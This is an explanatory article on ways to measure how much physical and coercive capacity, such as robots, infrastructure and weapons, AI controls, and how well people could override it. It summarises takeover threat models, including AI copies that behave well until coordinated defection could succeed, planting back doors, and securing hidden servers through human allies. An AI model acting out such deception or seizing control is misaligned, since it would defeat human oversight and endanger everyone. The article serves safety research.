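# Indicators of How Much Physical and Coercive Capacity AI Controls

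## Why measure what AI physically controls

Indicators of AI-controlled capacity are repeated measurements of how many machines, infrastructure systems and weapons AI directs, and of how easily people could take back control of them. Interest in these indicators comes from research on AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems end up in charge of the world against the wishes of the people who built them. Much of that research is about what AI systems can do or what goals they may have picked up in training, whereas these indicators measure how much control people have already given them.

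Physical capacity is the ability to move, make, power or damage things in the world through machines. Coercive capacity is the part of physical capacity that can harm people or force them to comply: weapons, policing and the systems that direct both. A machine or process is AI-controlled when an AI system decides what it does without a person approving each action. For example, a delivery robot that picks its own route counts, but a power station does not if its operator reads an AI's recommendation and then decides. However, an operator who always follows the recommendation provides little check on the AI.

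### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who had moved from work on global poverty to AI risk, set out the argument behind these measurements in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky puts the question of motive aside. Suppose, for whatever reason, that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity: who wins? By defeat he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The argument runs roughly like this:

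1. Developers build an AI system that can do about what a person working remotely at a computer can do. It need not be cleverer than people.
2. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so its owner can immediately run hundreds of millions of copies.
3. The copies are profitable. People put them to work all through the economy, and in time that work includes operating cars, robots, military drones and aircraft.
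4. Copies that are hostile to people mostly behave themselves, because isolated attacks would fail.
5. Once acting together would succeed, they act together. People then face an opponent that rivals them in number and already operates much of the equipment they would fight with.

The figure of hundreds of millions comes from a calculation in which Karnofsky borrows a framework from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one running copy uses 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing used for training could then run a single copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to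 rent more hardware. Both inputs are very uncertain guesses, but an error of a factor of ten would still leave 30 million workers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly imagines 50 million geniuses appearing in a data centre and asks how a national security adviser should assess them.

An obvious objection is that programs have no bodies and people can unplug servers. Amodei calls the lack of a body the best possible counterargument, but answers that AI could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, or speed up the building of new robots. Karnofsky concedes that people could drastically cut the number of AIs by attacking or shutting down the few places that house most of the servers. But he thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way to secure servers that people could not shut down,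 for instance by having human allies rent them or by faking normal work on a company's own machines. He does not think AI control of robots and weapons is strictly necessary, since hidden AIs could gather money, helpers and weapons of their own, but he expects it by default. Such control makes every later step easier.

Another reply is that rival companies and governments will own rival AIs, which will hold each other in check. Karnofsky accepts that this answers many horror stories about military technology, but he argues that it fails if the AIs as a group have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate to achieve them.

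### Correlated defection

Correlated defection means many AI systems turning against their operators at about the same time because they share a cause, such as the same training. The correlation matters more than the individual risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's drones, power stations and trucks run on three AI systems, each with a 1% chance of turning against its operators in any given year. All three would turn in the same year about once in a million years if the chances are independent, but about once in a hundred years if the systems are copies of one model with the same flaw. Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point about safeguards against AI misbehaviour, arguing that stacking several imperfect ones helps only to the extent that they don't all fail together.

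The shared cause could be a local shock rather than a plot. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a "correlated automation failure" in which a shock makes a few automated systems fail, their failure makes the shock bigger, and more systems fail in turn. In this scenario, some of the systems have been seeking influence all along and can now gain more from the breakdown than from continuing to behave well.

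Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted this in the discussion under Christiano's post. Ngo pointed out that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have reason to police one another. Ngo also compared the scenario to every head of government launching a coup on the same day. The world probably couldn't recover from that either, but nobody worries about it because heads of government have no way to coordinate it. Wei Dai replied that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders broke away without an elaborate pact. Neither analogy settles much. Copies of one model have more or less the same mind, unlike heads of government, so Ngo's comparison seems weakest where the systems are most alike. But Ngo's broader complaint is fair, because the 2019 story leaves open whether AI must control armies, or basic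 infrastructure, before such a failure becomes irrecoverable.

### Why there is a threshold

Above some level of AI-controlled capacity, people could no longer defeat a correlated defection. A defection below that threshold would be an accident, possibly a terrible one, but a defection above it would be permanent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a similar idea, a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to a collective of AI workers much more powerful than they are, they have no other options, and the collective could stop them from reversing course.

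If hostile AI systems behave well for as long as rebellion would fail, then years of good behaviour below the threshold are weak evidence of how they will behave above it. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that in civil wars and revolutions people start fighting quite quickly once they see a chance of success. Capacity is worth measuring largely because robots, substations and drones can be counted, whereas intentions are hard to inspect.

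The threshold depends on how well people can fight back, how many AI systems stay loyal, and whether attack or defence has the advantage, so it isn't a fixed number of robots. It may also be lower than the force needed to defeat all of humanity at once. Carl Shulman, a researcher who pressed Christiano on the role of military force, observed that humanity isn't unified, so a rogue AI could act before it was that strong. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), a study of how a few people might use AI to seize a state, notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

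Some researchers think the danger is remote. RAND, a US research organisation, has studied how AI might cause human extinction, and its scientist Michael Vermeer concluded that this was possible but extremely difficult (ConsumerAffairs, *RAND Scientist*, 2025). His finding only partly applies to the threshold, because killing everyone is much harder than defeating people in Karnofsky's sense, which includes containing them.

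### Share of work or share of capacity

If the threshold can't be observed, a proxy is needed. The two main candidates are the share of a society's work that AI does and the share of its physical and coercive capacity that AI controls.

The share of work done by AI can be a misleading measure of how exposed a country is to AI systems turning against it. Suppose that in one country AI writes most of the software, while people run the power stations and the armed forces. In a second country, people write most of the software, but AI runs the power stations and flies the military drones, and nobody approves its individual decisions. Because software is a large and well-paid industry, the first country may look more exposed by share of work. If every AI system in both countries defected at once, the first country would lose its supply of new code and a good deal of money, but it would still have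 electricity and an army while it worked out what to do. The second country would lose electricity, and its military drones could be used against it.

The contrast isn't absolute, because power stations run on software too. An AI that writes such software could leave itself hidden access to use later, and Karnofsky mentions robots that leave the factory with back doors. But this takes an extra step, which people have some chance of catching.

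There is still a serious case for measuring AI's share of work. Karnofsky's reasoning starts from population and resources and brings in weapons later. Cotra, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), grades each sector of the economy by how it would fare without its people or without its AI. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can barely keep producing, "parity" when losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Coercive capacity still matters at the top of this scale. Cotra expects that by the time AI reaches supremacy in producing its own chips, power and equipment, every country will depend on a wholly automated military, and takeover would then be trivial for AI systems with that goal.

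AI's share of work also suits a different account of how people might lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI defecting. Economies and states serve people fairly well because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in those roles, that need disappears, and people lose influence even though every individual AI does what its owner asks. The paper proposes tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. It also proposes tracking AI's role in the security apparatus, because soldiers and police can refuse an order, which matters for the defection argument too. It leaves the level at which human influence becomes critically compromised as an open research question.

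The case for measuring AI's share of capacity is that the outcome of a defection would depend on force and infrastructure. Shulman urged Christiano to say plainly that such stories end with AI controlling the means of coercive force, by whatever route. *The Industrial Explosion*, another Forethought study, likewise describes AI control of new physical capacity as a step in many routes to AI takeover.

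Physical capacity also needs its own measurements because it can lag far behind AI's ability to do desk work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI might become self-sufficient, meaning that it would have enough robots, mines, factories and power stations to keep copying itself if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, mostly because change in the physical world is slow. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose sidewalk delivery robots worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch, including how many humanoid robots factories produce and how good the robots' hands are. Cotra would also count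 the people AI still needs, who she guesses now number in the tens of millions.

Self-sufficiency would be a poor warning sign of an AI takeover, since Cotra concedes in an earlier Planned Obsolescence post that AI systems could plausibly take over and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

### What an indicator can show

An indicator is a quantity that people measure repeatedly because they expect it to move with something they cannot observe directly, in this case the distance to the threshold. Counts of machines measure what a defection could achieve but not how likely one is, so a rising indicator does not prove danger. A country could hand a million robots to AI and be safe, because the AI is trustworthy or because people can shut the robots down within hours. Danger could also come through some route that doesn't require robots, even in a country with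 hardly any.

A leading indicator changes before the thing it stands for, as building permits rise before the number of houses does, while a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Orders for robots and new robot factories are leading indicators. A yearly count of robots in use lags, especially if statisticians need months to publish it. The delay could matter a good deal, because AI can gain control of existing machines faster than new ones can be built. Researchers at RAND warn that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from embodying a hostile AI. A robot that follows a fixed program today would not count as AI-controlled, but it could count tomorrow if its software were updated. The number of machines that could accept such an update is therefore a leading indicator of the number that AI controls.

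Christiano would go further and call coercive capacity itself a lagging indicator. He argued to Shulman that by the time robot armies could beat a united humanity, the failure has probably already happened, and the blame belongs to the earlier point when people lost control of events. If he is right, counting autonomous weapons alone would reveal the problem too late. AI's share of work would then be worth tracking as an earlier signal, while its share of capacity would be closer to the harm and harder to explain away.

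Five quantities would describe most of AI's physical position: the number of robots in use, their autonomy (how much they do without human direction or rescue), the share of infrastructure operations, such as power grids and freight, that AI runs, the number of autonomous weapons, and override capacity. Autonomous weapons are those that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Override capacity is people's practical ability to stop AI-controlled machines and keep the machines' work going without them in the time available. It offsets the other four quantities, since the more of it people have, the more machines they can hand over before they reach the threshold. What the machine counts imply also depends on how many of the machines run on the same AI, because a million robots divided among a hundred unrelated systems are far less likely to turn against people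 at the same time than a million robots on one system.

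## What current AI statistics count and what they leave out

The best-known statistics on the spread of AI come from research on jobs, productivity or sales. They include counts of the firms or workers that use AI, estimates of which tasks it could help with, and tests of how well it does them. These statistics have some bearing on arguments about AI takeover, since a society that uses no AI can't have given it much control. But hardly any show whether AI operates a machine, whether a person approves its actions, or whether anyone could take over from it.

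### Surveys of firms and workers

The US Census Bureau runs the most frequent of the large surveys. It divides about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys one group every two weeks, asking whether each business used AI in any of its functions during the past two weeks. In the latest results, 25.0% of businesses said yes and 28.2% expected to use AI within six months (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Only about one business in ten responded during the period examined in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues 2026). The survey leaves out farms and, because it covers only businesses, the armed forces and the police, which together hold most of a country's coercive capacity.

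The U.S. Census Bureau has changed its AI question twice in a year. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that until November 2025 the question covered AI used "in producing goods or services", as opposed to simple tasks like drafting emails. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that when the Bureau broadened the wording to any business function, the share of manufacturers reporting AI use rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%. That implies a rise from about 5% to about 12%. Ordinary growth may explain a little of the increase, but most manufacturers that now say yes seem to use AI outside production. The old question was therefore more useful for measuring physical capacity.

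On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Census Bureau has therefore asked businesses since October whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI". The new name seems to have made little difference to the results. The last survey with the old wording gave 24.6%, and the next two gave 24.2% and 25.0%, according to figures a consultancy compiled for Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

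Other surveys report much higher adoption. For late 2025, Allen compares estimates that 18% of US firms use AI, that 41% of workers use generative AI in their jobs, and that 78% of the labour force works at a firm that has adopted AI. These can all be roughly right because large firms are the heaviest users, and firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of the workers. Counting firms therefore gives a far lower number than counting the people who work in them. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms use AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

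The consulting firm McKinsey reports a still higher figure in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of 1,719 people, many of them senior executives, in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function, though only 37% credited it with any effect on operating profit. Two other questions relate more closely to control. McKinsey asked about AI agents, which it defines as systems that plan and carry out several steps of work on their own, and only 3% of respondents said their organisation had moved past pilots with agents in manufacturing. It also asked whether the organisation had decided when a person must check an AI's output, which shows whether a rule exists but not whether the checks catch anything.

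Gallup, a polling company, asks employees how often they use AI in their own jobs. In August 2026, 16% said daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A year earlier, 10% said daily and 45% at least a few times a year, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. Daily use is 44% in technology but between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries Gallup tracks.

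A survey of workers can miss growth in what AI controls because it leaves out the workers AI has replaced. If a warehouse replaces its pickers with machines that AI directs, those pickers are no longer among the warehouse employees Gallup can survey. The share of employees who use AI may stay the same or fall while AI takes control of the warehouse.

### Exposure, usage and ability

Measures of job exposure estimate which work AI could change, whether or not anyone has adopted it. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. The paper estimates that about 80% of US workers have jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks are exposed, and that about 19% have jobs in which at least half are. Physical jobs score low on this kind of measure because it counts only help from language models.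 Operators of farm machinery had no exposed tasks, although a self-driving tractor would take over much of what they do.

Usage data show what people ask AI to do. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its Claude models by the occupational task they resemble and by whether the user hands the task over or works on it with the model. In the first edition, from February 2025, users handed the task over in 43% of conversations. This measures autonomy roughly, which most of the surveys don't do. However, Anthropic can't see what users do with the results. Code that Claude wrote might end up in a game or in the control software of a power station, and the index would count both conversations the same way.

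The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures AI's ability rather than its use. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. These results suggest that Karnofsky's starting premise, an AI that can do a remote worker's job, went from far-fetched to partly true in thirteen months. The index doesn't test the later steps of his argument, because it includes only projects that a person can finish at a computer.

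### Why one "yes" can hide a plant

The Census Bureau's AI adoption rate counts the companies that use AI but doesn't measure how much the AI controls. A dairy company with one large plant could truthfully report that it uses AI because an employee wrote a yoghurt advertisement with a chatbot. Suppose it then connected an AI system to the plant, and the system set the pasteurising temperatures, opened and closed the valves and dispatched the trucks without anyone approving its decisions. The company would give the same answer on the next form, so the national adoption rate wouldn't change, even though AI had gone from controlling nothing at the dairy to controlling nearly all of it.

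The current form makes this mixing more likely because it lists marketing text and computer vision for quality control as examples under the same question, as Willison's copy of the wording shows. The count also gives every firm equal weight, so a company with five hundred warehouses counts the same as a consultant with one assistant.

More detailed Census data suggest that firms using AI still typically use it for office work. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on questions the Bureau added in the winter of 2025–26, Bonney and colleagues found that 52% of these firms used AI for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and 41% for IT, while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses. Two thirds used it only to help with tasks that people still do. The paper also reports that AI had led to job cuts at just 2% of firms. These findings are fairly reassuring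 about the average firm, but the average is a poor guide to the threshold if control of a few utilities, freight companies or arms makers would matter more than control of thousands of marketing departments.

The Bureau asked better questions in a 2021 survey of about 30,000 manufacturing plants, described in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025). For each of six functions, including production scheduling, equipment maintenance and logistics, managers said whether the plant used AI for none of the work, up to half, more than half or nearly all. They also reported whether the plant had robots or guided vehicles that used AI. About 23% of plants used AI in some form, or 13% under a stricter definition.

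That survey would have recorded the change at the dairy, but it is now five years old, and the Bureau had run earlier versions only in 2010 and 2015. It also did not establish who made the final decision, since AI could do "nearly all" of a plant's scheduling while a manager signed off on every schedule. Dinlersoz and colleagues explain that large surveys allow detailed questions but take long to collect and publish, whereas quick ones need simple questions. The Bureau also has to guess which machines to ask about. In 2017 it began counting supermarkets with self-checkout lanes, but some chains then removed the lanes, and Amazon opened shops that had no checkout.

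### Measuring influence instead of use

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, proposes measuring AI's influence directly by tracking its shares of GDP, corporate decisions and security work, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. It also proposes tracking how complex legislation has become, as a sign of whether people can still follow their own laws. Unsupervised spending would be particularly useful here because it captures delegation and could in principle be compiled from payment records. But the list is a research agenda, and most of its items have no regular data series.

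The website *Tracking AI Influence* presents three key indicators and a feed of recent news, with the stated aim of following AI's influence over the economy, culture and the state. It describes AI taking over roles in labour, creativity, governance, companionship and decision-making. Some of these would include machines and policing, but the site doesn't set out to measure those separately, so it tracks gradual disempowerment more than physical control.

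A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that many proposals of this kind don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If AI writes everyone's code, people may have lost control of their software, or they may simply be getting more done. The post suggests several remedies:

- Researchers could interview the people who use AI in a given sector, or ask them whether they feel disempowered.
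- They could borrow formal definitions of power from AI theory, which rate a position by how well someone in it could pursue many different goals.
- They could check whether people can predict what a system will do. The post's example is an artist, who is empowered if they can realise a particular vision, whereas prompting an image generator is closer to choosing among whatever comes out.
- They could test whether overseers are "rubber-stamping" AI decisions, by sending them bad decisions that they ought to reject and counting how many get through.

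Interviews would add useful context, but self-reports seem like weak evidence on their own, since an operator who agrees with every AI recommendation may feel entirely in charge. The formal definitions are precise, but it is hard to see how anyone would compute them for a power company. The post notes that a person holding a remote control for the universe has little power without knowing what the buttons do.

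Planting bad decisions is the most promising of these ideas, because it produces a number that different workplaces could compare. It takes a fair amount of testing, because an operator who misses 14% of bad decisions would still catch twenty in a row about one time in twenty. The planted errors would also have to be as subtle as the ones a hostile AI would choose, and the testers would need to stop them before they reached real equipment. One commenter under the post adds that overseers may spot a problem and still not act, because they fear liability or their organisation responds slowly. The test also only works where a person approves decisions, so it could not be used at the dairy after June.

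The post is right that adopting AI is not the same as being disempowered by it, but the takeover argument depends more on which machines AI could control than on whether their owners are empowered. A farmer with ten self-driving tractors can work more land and is more powerful in the ordinary sense, but if the tractors' AI defected, it would still control all ten. The table therefore shows which existing statistics record the machine, its autonomy, or whether people can override it.

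| Statistic | Unit it counts | The machine? | The degree of autonomy? | The possibility of override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | Firms | No | No | No |
| Census extra questions, 2025–26 | Firms and their functions | No | Partly: whether AI helps with tasks or replaces them | No |
| Census plant survey, 2021 | Manufacturing plants | Yes: whether a plant has AI-enabled robots or guided vehicles | Partly: how much of each function uses AI | No |
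| Gallup worker survey | Employees | No | No | No |
| McKinsey survey | Respondents, answering for their organisations | No | Partly: agents separately from chatbots | Partly: whether a rule for human checks exists |
| Job exposure | Tasks within occupations | No | No | No |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Conversations with Claude | No | Partly: whether the user hands the task over | No |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | No | Partly: whether an agent can finish a project alone | No |

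## How to define AI-controlled capacity as a quantity

None of the statistics in the table combines how much a machine can do with whether AI directs it and whether people could regain control of it. The fairly simple formula below combines all three. It is an illustration, not an established index, but it shows which numbers someone would have to collect.

### From a count of machines to a share

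The formula covers one function at a time, such as unloading ships or generating electricity. Each type of machine that does the job needs four numbers:

- **N**, the number of machines.
- **u**, the fraction in working use, which leaves out machines that are broken, mothballed or still in crates.
- **c**, the capacity of each machine, in whatever unit suits the function: tonnes moved per hour, megawatts, munitions delivered per day.
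- **a**, the fraction of that capacity that is AI-controlled.

The function as a whole needs one more number, **R(t)**, the capacity that people could recover from AI within a stated time t. Adding up over every type of machine, including those that people run, gives two results:

AI-controlled share = sum of (N × u × c × a) ÷ sum of (N × u × c)

Share not recoverable within t = [sum of (N × u × c × a) − R(t)] ÷ sum of (N × u × c)

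In a hypothetical port with 100 equal cranes, all in use, AI controls 60. On another 20, AI recommends each lift and a driver decides. Drivers run the last 20 without AI. The staff on shift could take back control of 40 of the 60 AI-controlled cranes within an hour. The AI-controlled share is therefore 60 ÷ 100, or 60%, and the share that staff could not take back within an hour is (60 − 40) ÷ 100, or 20%.

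Neither figure includes the 20 AI-advised cranes, because a driver approves every lift. If those drivers accept whatever the AI recommends, 60% is too low and 80% may be more accurate, so it would be sensible to publish the advised share as well. The AI-controlled share also depends on how much each crane can move. If each AI-controlled crane moved 20 containers an hour and each of the others moved 30, the share would be 50%.

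R(t) will be mostly guesswork until somebody runs drills, but staffing at real ports suggests that 40 out of 60 is too high. According to ABB, which makes crane control systems, one operator can supervise around 25 automated stacking cranes because the operator mostly handles exceptions, though a ship-to-shore crane usually still needs its own operator. In Port Technology's *Watch ABB's Final #RemoteCraneOperators Video*, an operator at Long Beach Container Terminal in California describes three desks "babysitting 32 cranes". If one person can drive only one crane by hand, three people could take back three of the 32.

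If three such operators watched the imaginary port's 60 AI-controlled cranes, its unrecoverable share would be 57% instead of 20%, although its AI-controlled share would still be 60%. The 40 drivers working the other cranes couldn't help, because each crane they took over would leave another without a driver.

### What to divide by

The choice of denominator can change the answer a great deal. *Automated Container Terminals, 2025*, from Port Economics, Management and Policy, lists 76 container terminals with some form of automation. They make up 9.0% of the world's main terminals by number but 14.7% by area, because automated terminals tend to be large. A 2021 International Transport Forum report, as summarised by Freight News, found 53 automated terminals with about 4% of the world's container terminal capacity. Growth explains some of the difference between the two sources, but a terminal's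 area is also a poor guide to how many containers it can move.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, produced a much higher figure. It looked at ten large foreign ports in 2023 and found automated cargo-handling equipment at nine. But it counted a port as having a technology if at least one of its terminals did, so its figure has the same flaw as the dairy company's "yes" in the business survey.

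For the takeover argument, the best denominator is the function's total working capacity, because the argument depends on how much would still run if the AI-controlled part turned hostile. The total has to include human-run machines, or the figure would be near 100% for any country that had automated anything. A mothballed manual crane doesn't belong in the total, but it counts towards R(t) if a crew could start it in time.

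The area covered also matters, since the imaginary port might handle a tenth of its country's containers or all of them. One reasonable rule is to include all the machines that could replace one another within the stated recovery time. Ships can divert to another port in a day or two, so the area could be a whole coastline if the recovery time is a week, but little more than the port itself if it is an hour.

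"Automated" is also a broader category than "AI-controlled". In the 2025 inventory, 50 of the 76 terminals automate only the vertical movements in their stacking yards. Its top category, "completely automated", includes terminals where people drive the ship-to-shore cranes by remote control. Many automated machines also follow fixed rules. So the shares above are better read as rough upper limits on what AI controls at ports.

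Some machines are hard to score because they do most of a task but can't finish it without a person. GAO describes semi-automated equipment that moves a container most of the way, then needs a person, in the cab or at a remote desk, to guide it through the last few inches. Measured by distance, such a crane is almost entirely machine-controlled, so *a* might be 0.95 or higher. The score would be much lower if it were based on whether the crane can complete a lift without a person.

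### The removal test

The formula works within a function because all the machines do the same kind of thing. It can't combine functions. Megawatts and missiles can't be added without a conversion rate, and the choice of rate largely determines the total. An index based on energy would give an arsenal almost no weight, because a 1,000-megawatt power station generates about as much energy in two seconds as half a tonne of TNT releases. An index based on price would be little better, since a cheap drone can wreck an expensive transformer.

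The removal test estimates what percentage of a function's output would be lost if all the people, or all the AI systems, were removed. Because the result is a percentage whether the output is electricity, freight or air strikes, different functions can be compared. Adding them up would still require a judgement about how much each one matters. The test also settles the case of the semi-automated crane, which delivers nothing without people, so removing them causes a 100% loss.

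Cotra's three milestones, which she set out in Planned Obsolescence, are thresholds on this test:

- **Adequacy:** removing the people costs less than 100% of output.
- **Parity:** removing the AI costs more output than removing the people. People may still be better at many important parts of the work.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people raises output. Cotra's example is chess, where a person on a computer's team can at best agree with every move.

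She argues that no major sector of the economy has ever been adequate by this standard. Farms have far more machinery than a thousand years ago, but if nobody could do farm work, the machines would stand idle and everyone would still starve.

It is tempting to assume that the two losses are shares of a whole, so that if removing the people costs 70%, removing the machines must cost 30%. Cotra points out that they need not add up to 100%, because people and machines often depend on each other. Farming without people would lose all its output, and farming without machines would probably lose well over 90%, which makes more than 190% in total. Variations on the port give totals on both sides of 100%:

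| The port | Loss without people | Loss without AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 AI-controlled and 40 human-run cranes, all busy | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| The same cranes, but only enough ships to keep 70 busy | 14% | 43% | 57% |
| AI controls every crane, and people must unfasten every container first | 100% | 100% | 200% |

The second port has spare cranes, so each side can partly cover for the other. In the third, the work happens in sequence and each side can stop it. The first port, judged by its cranes alone, has passed both adequacy and parity. The third has AI on every crane but hasn't reached adequacy. AI can therefore control a high share of capacity and still depend completely on people, which is one reason to report the removal test beside the formula.

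Using the test requires two further choices. One is which automation counts as the AI being removed, since one terminal at Rotterdam began automating in the early 1990s. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines parity as the point when a field would be better off firing all its people than going back to the AI of 2020. This baseline is cleaner because the older automation stays in place either way. But it may leave out too much for measuring takeover risk, since an AI that can send commands to a thirty-year-old crane controller also controls that crane.

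The other choice is how long to wait before measuring. A factory might run through the night with nobody there and stop within a month. Greenblatt allows a brief period for repurposing robots and factories, with no further progress in AI. In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge, such as which settings suit which machine, was in the heads of the people who disappeared. A loss of 100% in the first week could be a brief interruption or a permanent collapse, so a published figure would need a stated period.

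### AI research, AI production and war

Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and AI production, the two domains she expects to set the pace for all the others. AI research means designing and improving AI systems. AI production covers everything physical that goes into making and running them, including chips, chip factories, the equipment inside those factories, and power plants.

Only production bears directly on physical capacity. A company could reach supremacy in research, to the point where its human scientists slowed it down, and still need electricians and truck drivers to keep its data centres running. Research matters here mainly as a route to production. Cotra expects the AI systems that research supremacy produces to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data than current systems need. She thinks automating production would then mostly require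 installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Lee's doubts about hardware and repairs apply to this step.

In Greenblatt's comparison from spring 2026, Cotra's median dates for parity were early 2030 in research and mid-2032 in production. His own were early 2031 for research and late 2034 for a broader physical milestone. He explains that the gap between the medians is longer than the likely wait, because each forecast has a long tail of late outcomes. Still, both forecasters expect a period in which AI matters more than people for designing AI but not for building it. During that period, a measure of AI's share of research would overstate its role in physical production.

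Cotra thinks production supremacy would require such a wide range of physical and scientific skills that it implies supremacy in practically any physical contest with an objective result. She counts a result as objective if an alien who was told the goal could judge whether it had been achieved, as with launching something into space, mining ore or blowing something up. She therefore expects that people would be worse than useless in all such contests and that every country would by then rely on a wholly automated military.

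The inference about skill seems stronger than the inference about reliance. A government could keep people in command of its weapons by law even if that made the weapons less effective, although the pressure to stop would be severe in a war. Greenblatt doesn't depend on such an inference, because his definition of "AI stack + conflict parity" covers winning wars, including strategy, tactics and logistics, as well as maintaining and improving the AI stack. This is the safer approach for an indicator. Progress in chip factories is weak evidence about who controls the missiles, so weapons need to be measured separately.

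### Substitutes for a test nobody runs

Nobody runs the removal test, so AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. No government would withdraw all its grid engineers as an experiment, and Cotra notes that no one would bother handing research to AI systems that could only just manage it. In 2026, she thought AI research probably hadn't reached adequacy, because agents working alone would get stuck and progress would halt within weeks, but she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that it had. In an earlier Planned Obsolescence post, she expects similar uncertainty about physical production, with robots working throughout the production chain and nobody sure how replaceable the few remaining people are.

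Another problem is that, before adequacy, the loss without people stays at 100% whether a function needs ten million workers or ten. This is a good reason to count the people AI still needs, as Cotra proposes. Once that number is down to thousands or hundreds, a hostile AI might get by with a small group it had coerced or recruited. Lee doubts the number will fall that far soon, because robots may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile and still need somebody there for the last 1%, and the same is true of logging, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world.

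Lee accepts that AI could in theory run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. Under the removal test, such a society would look wholly dependent on people, even though AI made all the high-level decisions. The formula is also hard to apply to this case, because people can refuse an instruction, and it isn't clear whether following one counts as approving it.

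Strikes are probably the closest thing to a real removal. On 8 October 2025, the lashers at the port of Rotterdam, who secure and release containers aboard ships, stopped work. *48-Hour Lashing Strike Halts Container Operations at Port of Rotterdam* (Schuler, 2025) reported that the strike hit all the major container terminals, while tugs and pilots kept working. *Rotterdam Container Ops Remains at Standstill as Lashers Extend Strike* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) reported that container operations were still mostly halted two days later. *Court intervenes in Rotterdam’s biggest ever lasher strike* (ITF, 2025) reported that 700 lashers were on strike and about 25 container ships were waiting. The port authority said that no container ship could unload, although the lashers sent in a team to release nine containers of fresh fish before they spoiled. A court suspended the strike after five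 days, and the port expected clearing the backlog to take until the end of the month.

GAO describes some of Rotterdam's terminals as highly automated, so the strike illustrates the third port in the table. The automated cranes and vehicles were still there, but ship unloading stopped because one manual step, lashing, wasn't being done. Barges, trains and trucks don't need lashers, and landside handling continued as usual, according to Axxess International's *Rotterdam Labor Dispute Causes Renewed Port Delays Across Northern Europe* (2025). An analyst who treated "the port" as a single function would have missed this difference.

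A strike is better evidence against adequacy than for it. If removing 700 people stops a function, removing everyone would stop it too, so unloading container ships at Rotterdam was not adequate in October 2025. But a function that continues during a strike may still depend on people who kept working. In the same week, a protest by harbour pilots in Belgium cut traffic at Antwerp to 31 ships in a day, from a usual 60 to 80. The remaining traffic doesn't show whether ships could dock themselves, because the pilots had slowed down rather than left.

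Other disruptions have different faults:

- **Evacuations** can clear a site of everyone at once, but operators often shut the equipment down before they leave. Zero output may then reflect a safety rule rather than what the machines could have done.
- **Pandemic closures** last longer and cover many sites. They also reduce demand and usually exempt the workers a function can't do without, so a fall in output has several causes and a steady output proves little.
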